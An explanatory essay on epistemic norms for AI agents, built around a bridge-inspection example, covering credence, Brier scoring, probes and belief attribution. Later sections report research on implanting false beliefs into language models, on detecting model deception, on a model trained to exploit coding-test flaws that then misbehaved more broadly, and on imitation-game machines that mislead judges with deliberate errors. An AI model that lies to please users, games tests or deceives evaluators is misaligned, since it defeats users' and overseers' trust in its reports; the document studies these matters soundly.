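# Epistemic norms for artificial agents: how to judge what a machine believes and whether it knows

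## What it means to hold a machine to standards of belief

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Much of it concerns epistemic norms, the standards for forming, holding and revising beliefs, as distinct from standards of morality or prudence. People apply these norms to one another when they call a conclusion hasty or a suspicion unfounded. Since the 1960s, computer scientists and philosophers have also asked which norms suit artificial agents. An artificial agent is a built system that takes in information, represents its surroundings and acts or answers on that basis. The question now mostly concerns agents built around language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

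### A bridge-inspection agent and the basic terms

An agent that inspects road bridges might read strain gauges, microphones and cameras on the steelwork, and search drawings and old inspection reports. A language model then uses this material to answer an engineer's questions about whether a weld has a crack, what load the deck can carry, and what year the bridge was built.

Suppose an agent inspecting a bridge concludes that a weld under the third girder has a crack. If this conclusion is a belief, it represents the crack as being there and is defective if there is no crack. The second condition is needed because many states represent things without being beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note that someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, while someone who falsely believes it does. Similarly, the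 agent might simulate the deck with one cable severed. The simulation is not defective just because all the cables are intact, but the same content would be an error if the agent recorded it as a finding.

Beliefs vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) distinguishes outright belief, as in "I think I switched off the gas", from credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is. If an agent has a credence of 0.8 that a weld is cracked, 0.8 is its degree of confidence, not a belief about chances, since the weld either is cracked or isn't.

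Epistemic norms govern both kinds of state and the gathering of evidence that leads to them. One simple norm in the encyclopedia's article is that if one claim entails another, confidence in the first should not exceed confidence in the second. So the agent's credence that the crack is longer than ten millimetres should not be higher than its credence that it is longer than five. Whether to close the bridge is a practical question that these norms don't settle, because the answer depends on traffic, cost and danger as well as on the credence.

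The philosopher John Pollock, in *Rational Cognition*, gives a reason for separating questions about what to believe from questions about what to do. If two equally trustworthy people disagree about whether it is raining, it is reasonable to withhold belief. But it would be absurd for an ass to starve between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either; it should pick one. Likewise, an agent whose two equally good sensors conflict should suspend judgement about the crack, but an agent with two equally good detours to recommend should recommend one of them.

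The line between epistemic and ethical norms is harder to draw for machines. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) says that a developer can apply ethical constraints as a filter on what a system says, whereas epistemic norms have to shape the reasoning itself. It adds that this contrast is simplified, since ethical commitments can also enter through training.

Justification is the support that makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. Two freshly checked sensors that agree give the agent justification for believing there is a crack, even if the noise they picked up came from a loose bracket. Knowledge requires more than justification. On the traditional account it is justified true belief, but in 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases in which a justified true belief still seems to fall short of knowledge. For example, the agent might read "1962" off a plaque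 on a bridge's parapet and conclude that the bridge dates from that year. If workmen had moved the plaque there from another bridge, and this bridge also happened to date from 1962, the agent's belief would be true and justified, but the agent would have got the year right by luck.

Warrant is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it, though philosophers disagree about what that is. (Pollock instead uses the word for what an agent should conclude if it could complete all the relevant reasoning.) *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that Gettier's problem occurs in how present-day agents are built. According to the paper, common software frameworks erase the boundary between what an agent has observed and what its model has generated, so generated statements pass for knowledge.

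Pollock's lesson from Gettier for anyone building such an agent is that a thinker can behave entirely properly and still fail to know, through no fault of its own. He therefore separates procedural epistemology, which covers how to build a cognitive system, from descriptive epistemology, which covers how to describe what the system does once it runs. Rules for reasoning belong to the first and the analysis of knowledge to the second. The misplaced plaque does not justify changing the agent's rules for reading plaques, but a checker who learns of it should deny that the agent knew the year.

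### True answers, good beliefs and reliance

Three judgements about the agent are easy to confuse: that its answer is true, that it believes well, and that a user may rely on it. Suppose the agent says the bridge dates from 1962 only because many bridges in its training text do, and it happens to be right. Its answer is true, but its belief is a poor one. In the case of the loose bracket, the agent believed well but its answer was false. An assessor who marked down its reasoning for that error would teach its designers to distrust good evidence.

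Whether a user should rely on an agent depends partly on the user's evidence that it is reliable. An agent may reason very well about masonry arches, but if its developers have tested it only on steel, an engineer in charge of an arch should not rely on it yet. People also properly rely on things that have no beliefs, such as a spirit level.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, focus on reliance. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as acquiring information and avoiding error without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information environment around it. They acknowledge the dispute over whether such systems have justified beliefs but set it aside, because they hold that what matters for ethics and safety is the effect on people and other agents.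 In their view, trust should rest on competence the agent has demonstrated in the relevant domain, on claims that others can check and refute, and on conduct such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge. It should also rest partly on the agent's surroundings, because institutions such as peer review support the credibility of human experts and machines will need something comparable.

That is a sensible place for a regulator to start, but a designer may not be able to ignore the agent's beliefs. When the agent misses a crack, the designer has to find out whether the evidence was bad or the agent handled good evidence badly, because the two problems need different repairs. The conditions Marchal and colleagues set also depend on what happens inside the agent. They want it to supply an audit trail for each conclusion and to state when the conclusion would no longer hold. An audit trail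 is useful only if it records the reasoning that actually produced the answer, and they acknowledge that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible justification for an answer already chosen.

### Arational and irrational systems

Hofweber and colleagues call a system arational if the norms of rationality do not apply to it. A toaster, for example, is not reasoning badly when it burns the bread. The norms do apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Before judging whether a machine is rational, we therefore need to ask whether it has states of the right kind, such as beliefs, and whether norms apply to those states. Only then can we ask whether it complies with them. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence, which concern how beliefs fit together, apply to some language models and not to others, depending on how developers trained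 them.

Suppose an auditor finds that the inspection agent gives 1962 as the year of construction in one answer and 1958 in another. Anyone who paid for the agent has grounds to complain. But if the agent has no beliefs about the year, the inconsistency is a product defect rather than irrationality.

Part of an agent may be arational while the rest is not. Pollock observes that a person who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk but is not thereby irrational, because visual processing is not subject to rational assessment. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* describes "quick and inflexible" modules, which produce beliefs rapidly because they have assumptions about the environment built in. People predict the flight of a ball this way, assuming that it will not hit a telephone pole. Reasoning is slower and more flexible, and it handles the cases that the modules do not cover and overrules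 them when necessary. The agent's crack detector, which classifies a camera image in one step, resembles such a module. When frost on the lens produces a false alarm, the detector has malfunctioned. If the agent has a frost warning and accepts the alarm anyway, the fault lies in its reasoning, and it at least makes sense to call the agent irrational.

For Pollock, rational assessment begins with introspection, when a thinker can monitor its own reasoning, notice a departure from the norms and correct it. This ability also separates a broken rule from a mere regularity in how the thinker works. People who fail a logic puzzle usually see the mistake once someone explains it, which suggests that they already had the right rule. The same test could be tried on the agent by showing it both dates and seeing whether it goes back to the documents. The test is weaker for a machine than for a person,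 since a language model may withdraw an answer simply because training has made it tend to agree with users, and nobody has settled what would count as introspection in such a system.

### Two senses of "rational"

Some disagreements about whether machines are rational are disagreements about what "rational" means. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a deflationary sense, in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, from a representational sense, in which its conduct must also arise in the proper way from internal states that represent the world. The deflationary sense is common in artificial intelligence, and an inspection agent that finds the cracks it is supposed to find meets it almost trivially. People normally apply the representational sense to each other when they ask what someone believed and whether the belief was reasonable to act on.

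An agent can be rational in the deflationary sense even when its good performance has the wrong source. Suppose an agent gives correct load limits for every bridge in a test by copying the limit of whichever bridge in its files has the most similar name. The trick works because neighbouring bridges often have similar names and share a design. The agent is rational in the deflationary sense throughout the test, but an engineer who knew about the trick would expect it to fail at the first bridge with an unusual design, and could say in advance roughly how. Hofweber and colleagues argue more generally that a system whose intelligence does not come from representational states will need a very different kind of explanation and prediction from a human being. Test scores alone will not show whether a system's intelligence comes from such states.

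### How a language model gets its answers

A language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict how text continues by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make those probabilities match the training text as closely as possible. At this stage, the model completes "The bridge opened in" with a likely continuation, whether or not it is true of any particular bridge. Post-training then rewards chosen qualities in the model's answers. In one widely used method, people rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and the language model's weights are adjusted to favour answers with high predicted ratings. Raters may reward helpfulness, brevity, elegance or truthfulness. The inspection agent also has sensors, which give it information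 about the bridge that does not come from anyone's text.

### Scoring credences

A credence of 0.8 is neither true nor false, so it needs a different assessment from an outright belief. One measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of such statements that are true. If the agent reports a credence of 0.8 that each of a hundred welds is cracked, about eighty of them should have cracks. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the probability of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained about half the time. Marchal and colleagues report overconfidence in language models too, but the studies they cite date from 2020 to 2023 and cover only models that are now old.

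Calibration is not enough by itself. If three welds in ten have cracks, an agent that gives every weld a 0.3 probability of being cracked is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which welds to repair. Brier wanted a score that would also reward telling the cases apart. He also worried that forecasters who knew the scoring system might "hedge" by reporting whatever would score well instead of what they thought.

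Brier's remedy was to score each forecast by the squared distance between it and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If a crack counts as 1 and no crack as 0, a reported credence of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 when there is a crack and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 when there is none. Brier added the squares for both possible outcomes, so his scores are twice these and run from 0 to 2. On his scale, ten actual rain forecasts averaged 0.19. A forecaster who always said 0.3, the true proportion of rainy occasions in the set, would have scored 0.42.

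The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. The proof is short. Let p be the agent's actual credence in the crack and q the credence it reports. By its own lights, the cost it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent raises its expected penalty if it reports anything other than its actual credence. With p at 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16, while rounding up to 1 or lowering the report to 0.6 raises it to 0.20.

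Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome, rather than its square, an agent with a credence of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting honestly and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so training on that score would reward exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, arguments of this type now most commonly assume strictly proper rules, under which the honest report is the only best one.

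A proper scoring rule gives an agent reason to report its actual credence, but it doesn't ensure that the credence is reasonable. An agent that is certain of a crack on no evidence will still expect its best score from reporting certainty. Its scores will suffer over many welds, if someone inspects them all, but a single outcome shows little. For example, the agent with the loose bracket received a penalty of 0.64 even though its credence was reasonable.

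### Where the question came from

Designers of artificial intelligence faced epistemological questions almost as soon as they tried to give a program general knowledge. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in a form from which solutions follow, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions and decides what to do. They thought most work so far had gone into the heuristic part. They called a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. A description of every particle in a bridge would fail that test, since nobody could use it to record that the deck was resurfaced last spring. They applied a similar demand to philosophy, arguing that a system of epistemology is "too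 vague" and should be rejected if nobody could, even in principle, write a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it. McCarthy took up the division again in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), where one of his questions was already about epistemic norms, namely what rules permit legitimate conclusions from the available facts.

In the mid-1980s Pollock began the OSCAR project, which aimed to state a general theory of rationality and run it as a program. The project centered on defeasible reasoning, in which later information can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable when the agent drew it. He reported that theories he had thought complete almost always failed when he first implemented them, often because whole parts were missing, and that these failures led him to change or abandon several.

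Pollock also faced the objection that human norms might be wrong for a machine. People do not seem to have modus tollens built in (the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A"), though they can learn it. An artificial agent that had it from the start would differ from us without being irrational. Pollock therefore distinguished human rationality from a generic rationality that any solution to the same design problem would share. He expected the two to overlap heavily, because he thought the problem could not be solved without many of the features of human reasoning. This is plausible for defeasible reasoning, which any agent with partial information seems to need. How far the claim extends is an open question, and Pollock conceded that some design choices in human cognition might be arbitrary.

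This line of work acquired the name "android epistemology" in the 1990s, and Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Hayes edited a collection with that title in 1995. The term covers the study of possible machines and their capacities for knowledge, belief, desire and action. *The Epistemological Foundations of Artificial Agents* (2003) continued this work by addressing a problem that every inspection agent has. The environment is usually more complex than the agent, which has to fit an unbounded world into a bounded memory. The paper suggests that philosophers' methods for dealing with scepticism may help.

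In early designs such as the reasoning program that McCarthy and Hayes proposed, the program's beliefs were written as sentences in a formal language, so an engineer could in principle look them up. Engineers can't do this with a language model, which has billions of weights and no list of such sentences.

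## Establishing what the agent believes

An agent that dates a bridge to 1962 in one answer and to 1958 in another may hold contradictory beliefs. It may also have revised its belief after reading another drawing, or have no belief about the year at all. An assessor has to find out which is the case before judging the agent.

The assessor should first specify which system they are examining and when. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model ordinarily starts each new conversation in the same state. However, what it reads during a conversation can temporarily change its apparent beliefs. The agent's model might lean towards 1962 before it opens the bridge's file and towards 1958 afterwards. A finding about the agent's belief should therefore name the model and the documents, readings and notes it had at the time. Next,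 the assessor chooses the evidence, which can come from the agent's answers, its other behaviour or its internal states. The assessor then repeats the test with other wordings and in other circumstances, because any single result may be due to the phrasing.

### Reading the agent's answers

The most direct method is to ask. One reply is weak evidence, since a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, but the distribution itself shows how strongly the model leans one way. Hofweber and colleagues use it to define a credence. Their problem is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence attaches to a whole claim, such as that weld 14 has a crack. They therefore put the claim p into a question, "Is it the case that p?", and consider how the model would continue. The simplest proposal equates the credence with the probability of "yes":

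cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?").

This comes out too low, because the model might agree by saying "indeed" or "sure". So they add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent and call the total as(p). The total is still too low as a credence. Some probability goes to replies that take no side, for example that the model cannot comment on such matters, and these have nothing to do with how strongly it believes p. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compute a matching total, ds(p), for replies that express dissent, and leave everything else out:

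cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose that, for weld 14, "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and other affirmations 0.09, so assent is 0.54. Dissent is 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 goes to replies such as "a qualified engineer should check this". Read as a credence, either 0.45 or 0.54 would suggest that the agent is close to undecided. Dividing assent by the sum of assent and dissent gives 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" in practice, though how well this approximates the full measure will vary between models. An assessor who cannot see the probabilities can estimate them by asking the question several hundred times in fresh conversations and counting the replies.

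Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from the assent total. If declared certainty counted towards the credence, nobody could use the credence to check whether the declaration was appropriate. They also measure credence in a claim and in its negation separately, so the two need not add up to 1. If the assessor asks whether weld 14 is free of cracks, the agent's credence might be 0.3 rather than the 0.1 that coherence requires. This incoherence counts against the agent.

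The ratio leaves out how often the agent declines to take sides. An agent with assent at 0.009 and dissent at 0.001 declines 99 times in 100 and still gets a credence of 0.9. An assessor should report the share of other replies next to the credence, because a credence based on one reply in a hundred is weak evidence of how the agent usually responds.

More seriously, the measure covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. An agent that has registered the crack but tells contractors what they want to hear might have an assent of 0.06 and a dissent of 0.54. The formula would then assign it a credence of 0.1, the same as for an honest agent that had found nothing. Because the formula uses only the agent's answers, it cannot distinguish a low credence from an insincere reply. Lying means asserting something contrary to what one believes, so detecting a lie requires identifying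 the belief independently of the model's text. Hofweber and colleagues leave open whether this can be done.

An assessor can conclude from the agent's answers that it favours a crack by nine to one when asked in this way. That is enough to score its reports and check their calibration, but not to show that they are sincere.

### Reading its behaviour

People's choices can reveal beliefs they hide when they speak. Someone offered a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows will show which they think is more likely. Paying people by their Brier score also gives them a reason to report their real credences. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that these methods work on language models, which cannot receive money and might not care about it if they could. They also think the models' behaviour is too limited to infer much from, because it is almost entirely text.

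An inspection agent that can order an ultrasonic test or close a lane gives an assessor more evidence of what it believes. If it says that weld 14 is sound and then orders a repair there, the order is a reason to doubt that it believes this. But an agent's actions depend on its aims as well as its beliefs, and a standing rule to repair every weld of a certain age would produce the same order.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem because calling a model deceptive requires some view of what it believes. The paper describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learnt that whining gets it outside. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide between these explanations. An assessor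 can test the agent similarly by changing the sensor readings while the contractor's wishes stay the same, then changing the wishes while the readings stay the same, and seeing which the agent's reports follow.

Some cases remain ambiguous even then. If the agent's instructions tell it to play a careless inspector, its statement that the weld is sound may express no belief at all. Instructions can also change what an agent believes, which can look like deception. Suppose the agent reports a crack in one conversation but denies it in another, where the operator's instructions say that a crew replaced the weld yesterday. The agent may deny the crack because it believes the operator. Smith and colleagues give examples in which prompts appear to alter a model's beliefs. They argue that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best, and that at worst the evidence may not determine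 a single answer.

The agent's behaviour supports the conclusion that it acts as though the weld had a crack in the situations the assessor has tried, and supports predictions about similar situations.

### Reading its internal states

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model. Engineers can record and change any number a network computes, which nobody can do with a brain. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes some of these numbers (called activations) while the model processes a sentence. Using only the activations, the probe classifies the sentence as one the model treats as true or as false. A probe that sorts sentences well may still have found something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

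**Accuracy.** The probe's outputs should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This excludes representations that track the truth too poorly to explain the model's good performance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth. It can only be tested on settled claims, and the true ones also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, which the probe may be detecting instead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained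 the probes on some other negations.

**Coherence.** The representation should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, give the same result when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and extend to combinations of sentences. For example, "The crack is to the left of the bolt" should get the same result as "The bolt is to the right of the crack". This excludes representations that follow surface wording. We can run the test without knowing which sentences are true, so it can cover welds that nobody has cut open.

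However, an agent can represent many coherent things that it does not believe. It might have a complete and consistent picture of a bridge as its designer drew it, while also registering that the builders departed from the drawings. The picture would pass a test of coherence, but the agent would not believe that the bridge matches it.

**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, decoded in the same way, serve every subject. A model fails this standard if one pattern marks truths about cracks and an unrelated one marks truths about dates. When a representation is uniform, an assessor can find it using settled claims and then read it on unsettled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein call the standard pragmatic, because a model that tracked truth piecemeal might have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically. They cite somewhat discouraging evidence from Samuel Marks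 and Max Tegmark, who found that the pattern for truth differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Uniformity alone is also weak evidence of belief, because a representation of what people commonly write could be just as uniform.

Under the **use** criterion, the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output, which excludes information it holds but doesn't use. To test this, researchers alter the representation and see whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model has to choose what to carry in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it pick a newspaper, the model was using that representation. For the inspection agent, researchers would push "weld 14 has a crack" towards false and check whether weld 14 drops off the repair list.

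Passing this test doesn't show that the representation is a belief either, because a representation of what the contractor wants to hear could also change the list. No one understands how these models work overall well enough to say exactly what a belief should do in one. An honest agent and a deceptive agent would both perform better with accurate beliefs, though they would give different answers.

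A representation that does well on all four standards supports a stronger conclusion than answers or behaviour do. The assessor can say that the agent registers the crack and relies on that information, whatever it tells the contractor. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have no such representation, in which case they think talk of belief would not be very useful.

Using truth and coherence to identify beliefs risks circularity, because they are also among the norms by which an assessor will later judge the agent. If only mostly true and consistent states count as beliefs, the agent earns no credit for having true and consistent beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions the model should be able to answer. They follow the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of what the speaker believes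 is true. The assessor can therefore identify the agent's beliefs with easy questions and then judge it on harder ones, where wrong answers do not rule out belief.

### Experiments with inserted beliefs

Researchers can also test methods of attribution by training a false belief into a model and checking whether that belief behaves like the model's other beliefs. In the most detailed experiments of this kind, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to the model's weights.

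The tests covered three aspects of "belief depth". The first was whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For example, a model that had learnt that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. The second was whether the model maintained the claim when challenged, including by a warning that it had just learnt something false and a four-turn debate with another model. The third was whether probes showed that the model represented the claim as true.

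Prompting and document training both made models use the claim in related tasks, while direct editing mostly failed. When challenged, prompted models often gave the claim up, but models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was blatantly false, and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. In a further test of six of the claims on a different model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on ordinary questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. This kind of pressure can therefore help an assessor distinguish pretence from belief.

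The results were less consistent for blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" describes that model well, and an assessor who used only one of the two tests would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the inserted claims as true, even in prompted models, which abandoned the claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, on a smaller Llama model, to distinguish inserted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe that detects a falsehood may be picking up traces left by the synthetic documents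 rather than the model's disbelief.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim, and tested it on claims it had not seen. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back twice, saying that authoritative sources contradicted the claim, the model gave in more often than models trained on documents about that one claim.

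The researchers also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's activations as it answered. When the prompt contained a false claim, the signal was strong in the original model and weak in the trained one, so the trained model did not seem to be rejecting the claim without saying so. Further training that rewarded the model for never mentioning the prompt raised the belief rate on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. Their measure also counts mentioning the prompt as a failure, even where an engineer would want the agent to do it. If the operator's instructions are the agent's only source for the year 1962, it ought to say so.

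A belief that holds up under questioning may still lack some of the effects one would expect it to have. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in coding tests as acceptable. The model then endorsed this view when questioned, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. Next they trained it to exploit such flaws. In earlier work, learning to do so had made models misbehave more widely, and a prompt calling the exploits acceptable had prevented this wider misbehavior. If the inserted belief had worked like the prompt, it should have prevented the misbehavior too.

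Instead, the models with the inserted belief misbehaved more than models without it. Their average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others (p = 0.008). Documents that created a new association, rather than overriding an old one, did steer later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between exploits and misconduct. The inserted belief is partly moral, so the result may not apply to a belief about a weld. But the result does show that a model can pass close questioning about a belief and still learn from later training in ways we would not expect from that belief.

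### Whether these states are beliefs at all

Someone might still refuse to call a state a belief even if it passed all these tests. Cappelen and Dever (2025), by contrast, hold in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full cognitive and linguistic agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that, because mental capacities depend on one another, a system that can understand a question must have many others, including beliefs.

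Much of Cappelen and Dever's case is a defence against dismissive arguments. Critics often call language models "just autocomplete", but a model can be autocomplete and also be more than that, as Michael Jordan was a basketball player and other things too. A more careful critic might say that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that a critic who leaves understanding out of "everything the model does" has already assumed that the model doesn't understand. They also deny that blunders show the absence of a mind, since children give irrelevant answers and adults remember things that never happened. If they are right, the agent's slip over 1958 is no evidence that it lacks beliefs.

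These replies succeed against the slogans, but refuting bad arguments against machine belief does not establish that machines have beliefs. An opponent will say that describing the model as "understanding" a question already assumes what is in dispute, so the case for machine belief depends heavily on whether such observations count as evidence. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter arguing that they do. The pair also deny that studying a network's internal workings can reveal its mental states, which conflicts with Herrmann and Levinstein's method, though both pairs take machine belief seriously.

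The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urges caution with words such as "believes". In a passage from 2022 that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he writes that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. They answer that this confuses what a system's training rewarded with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans nevertheless track the truth about many things, because doing so helps. The reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs, which is all they claim for it. Shanahan's qualification also matters, since an agent with cameras and strain gauges is more than a bare-bones model. (A related argument, that a text predictor lacks beliefs because truth is not its standard of correctness, bears on what belief formation should aim at.)

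Many researchers study a model's outputs without settling whether it really has beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, say that a model believes something when they mean that it behaves as if it does. They are more careful about claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. For those claims, they measured only changes in behaviour and do not describe them as changes in belief, because the model might just be going along with the prompt.

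On Cappelen and Dever's view, an assessor can say that the inspection agent believes the weld has a crack, and can criticise it for contradicting itself much as one would criticise a person. Someone who shares Shanahan's caution can still report that an answer was false and trace the error to the training data or the sensors, but would not call the agent irrational. An assessor who judges only outputs can score accuracy, calibration and consistency, and decide which of two agents to buy, but can't say whether a false "no crack" was a mistake or a lie. The remedy for a mistake may be a better sensor, but a lie makes the agent's other reports suspect too.

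## Deciding what belief formation should aim at: truth, imitation, deception or success

An assessor who calls a false "no crack" a mistake assumes that the agent should represent the weld as it is. A designer could instead have the agent try to answer as people would, say what its listeners will accept, or hold whatever beliefs lead to good repairs. These aims usually agree with truth, since people who write about bridges are mostly right, and accurate answers tend to persuade and to lead to sensible work. On a difficult bridge, however, the aims lead to different answers.

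Suppose a bridge was built in 1958, as the builder's signed drawings show. Nearly everything written about it since, including thirty years of inspection reports, gives the year as 1962, copied from a plaque. The county official who asks the agent for the year is sure it is 1965 and distrusts any tool that disagrees with him. The builders used some old, brittle steel, so the best tests for this bridge are the ones the manual reserves for bridges built before 1955.

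An agent that aims at truth should believe that the bridge dates from 1958. It should answer 1962 if it aims to imitate what people write, and 1965 if it aims to convince the official. If only successful action counts, it does best to believe a date such as, say, 1954, because that belief leads it to order the right tests.

Imitation and persuasion are primarily aims for the agent's answers, since it could believe 1958 and still say 1962 or 1965. But training that rewards only imitation or persuasion also shapes the internal states that produce the answers, so choosing an aim for the answers can also set the aim for the agent's beliefs.

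### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal for judging a machine by how well it imitates people is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by answering truthfully. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

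The rules give the machine no credit for true answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. An inspection agent playing the same game would have to pretend not to remember if someone asked what gauge 7 read at noon last Tuesday.

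The judge is trying to find out what the player is, and the machine wins when the judge gets this wrong, so winning involves misleading the judge. A machine that truthfully typed "I am a computer" would lose.

A winning machine doesn't necessarily need false beliefs. Knowing the right sum and the mistakes people make helps it give a plausible wrong one. An agent trying to convince the official also has to be right about what the official thinks. Deception is therefore a poor aim for belief formation, even for a deceiver, who needs true beliefs about the audience and often about the subject.

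Turing does use truth as a standard, but not for scoring the imitation game. He distinguishes errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where it types something false. A machine designed to type "0 = 1" all day would make an error of conclusion every time, even though it was working as designed.

### The case against the game, and the reply

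Patrick Hayes, who had earlier written with McCarthy on the philosophical problems of artificial intelligence, came to think that the field should abandon the Turing test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) argue that the test helped to start the field but had since become a burden on it.

Hayes and Ford's complaint that bears most directly on belief is that a player has to think constantly about the impression it is making. They cite research showing that American women tend to use more colour words than men. A man posing as a woman in the game would need to know this, work in words like "magenta", and be ready for a challenge about them, while a woman with a rich colour vocabulary would use such words without planning to. The game rewards the planning, and Hayes and Ford conclude that a machine built to win would be "an artificial con artist". They found signs of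 this in the Loebner competition, a contest based on the game, where a winning program sometimes mistyped a word deliberately and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Other objections concern measurement. Success in the game means that the judge found no difference between the two players, but the judge may simply have asked poor questions. The game also doesn't measure partial progress, since a man who gives himself away in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. Hayes and Ford also think human performance is the wrong target. Early designers of flying machines copied beaks and flapping wings, but progress came when the Wright brothers treated lift, power and control as separate engineering problems. An inspection agent that reads four hundred gauges at once and forgets nothing would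 lose the game within minutes, though it is valuable because it can do what a person can't.

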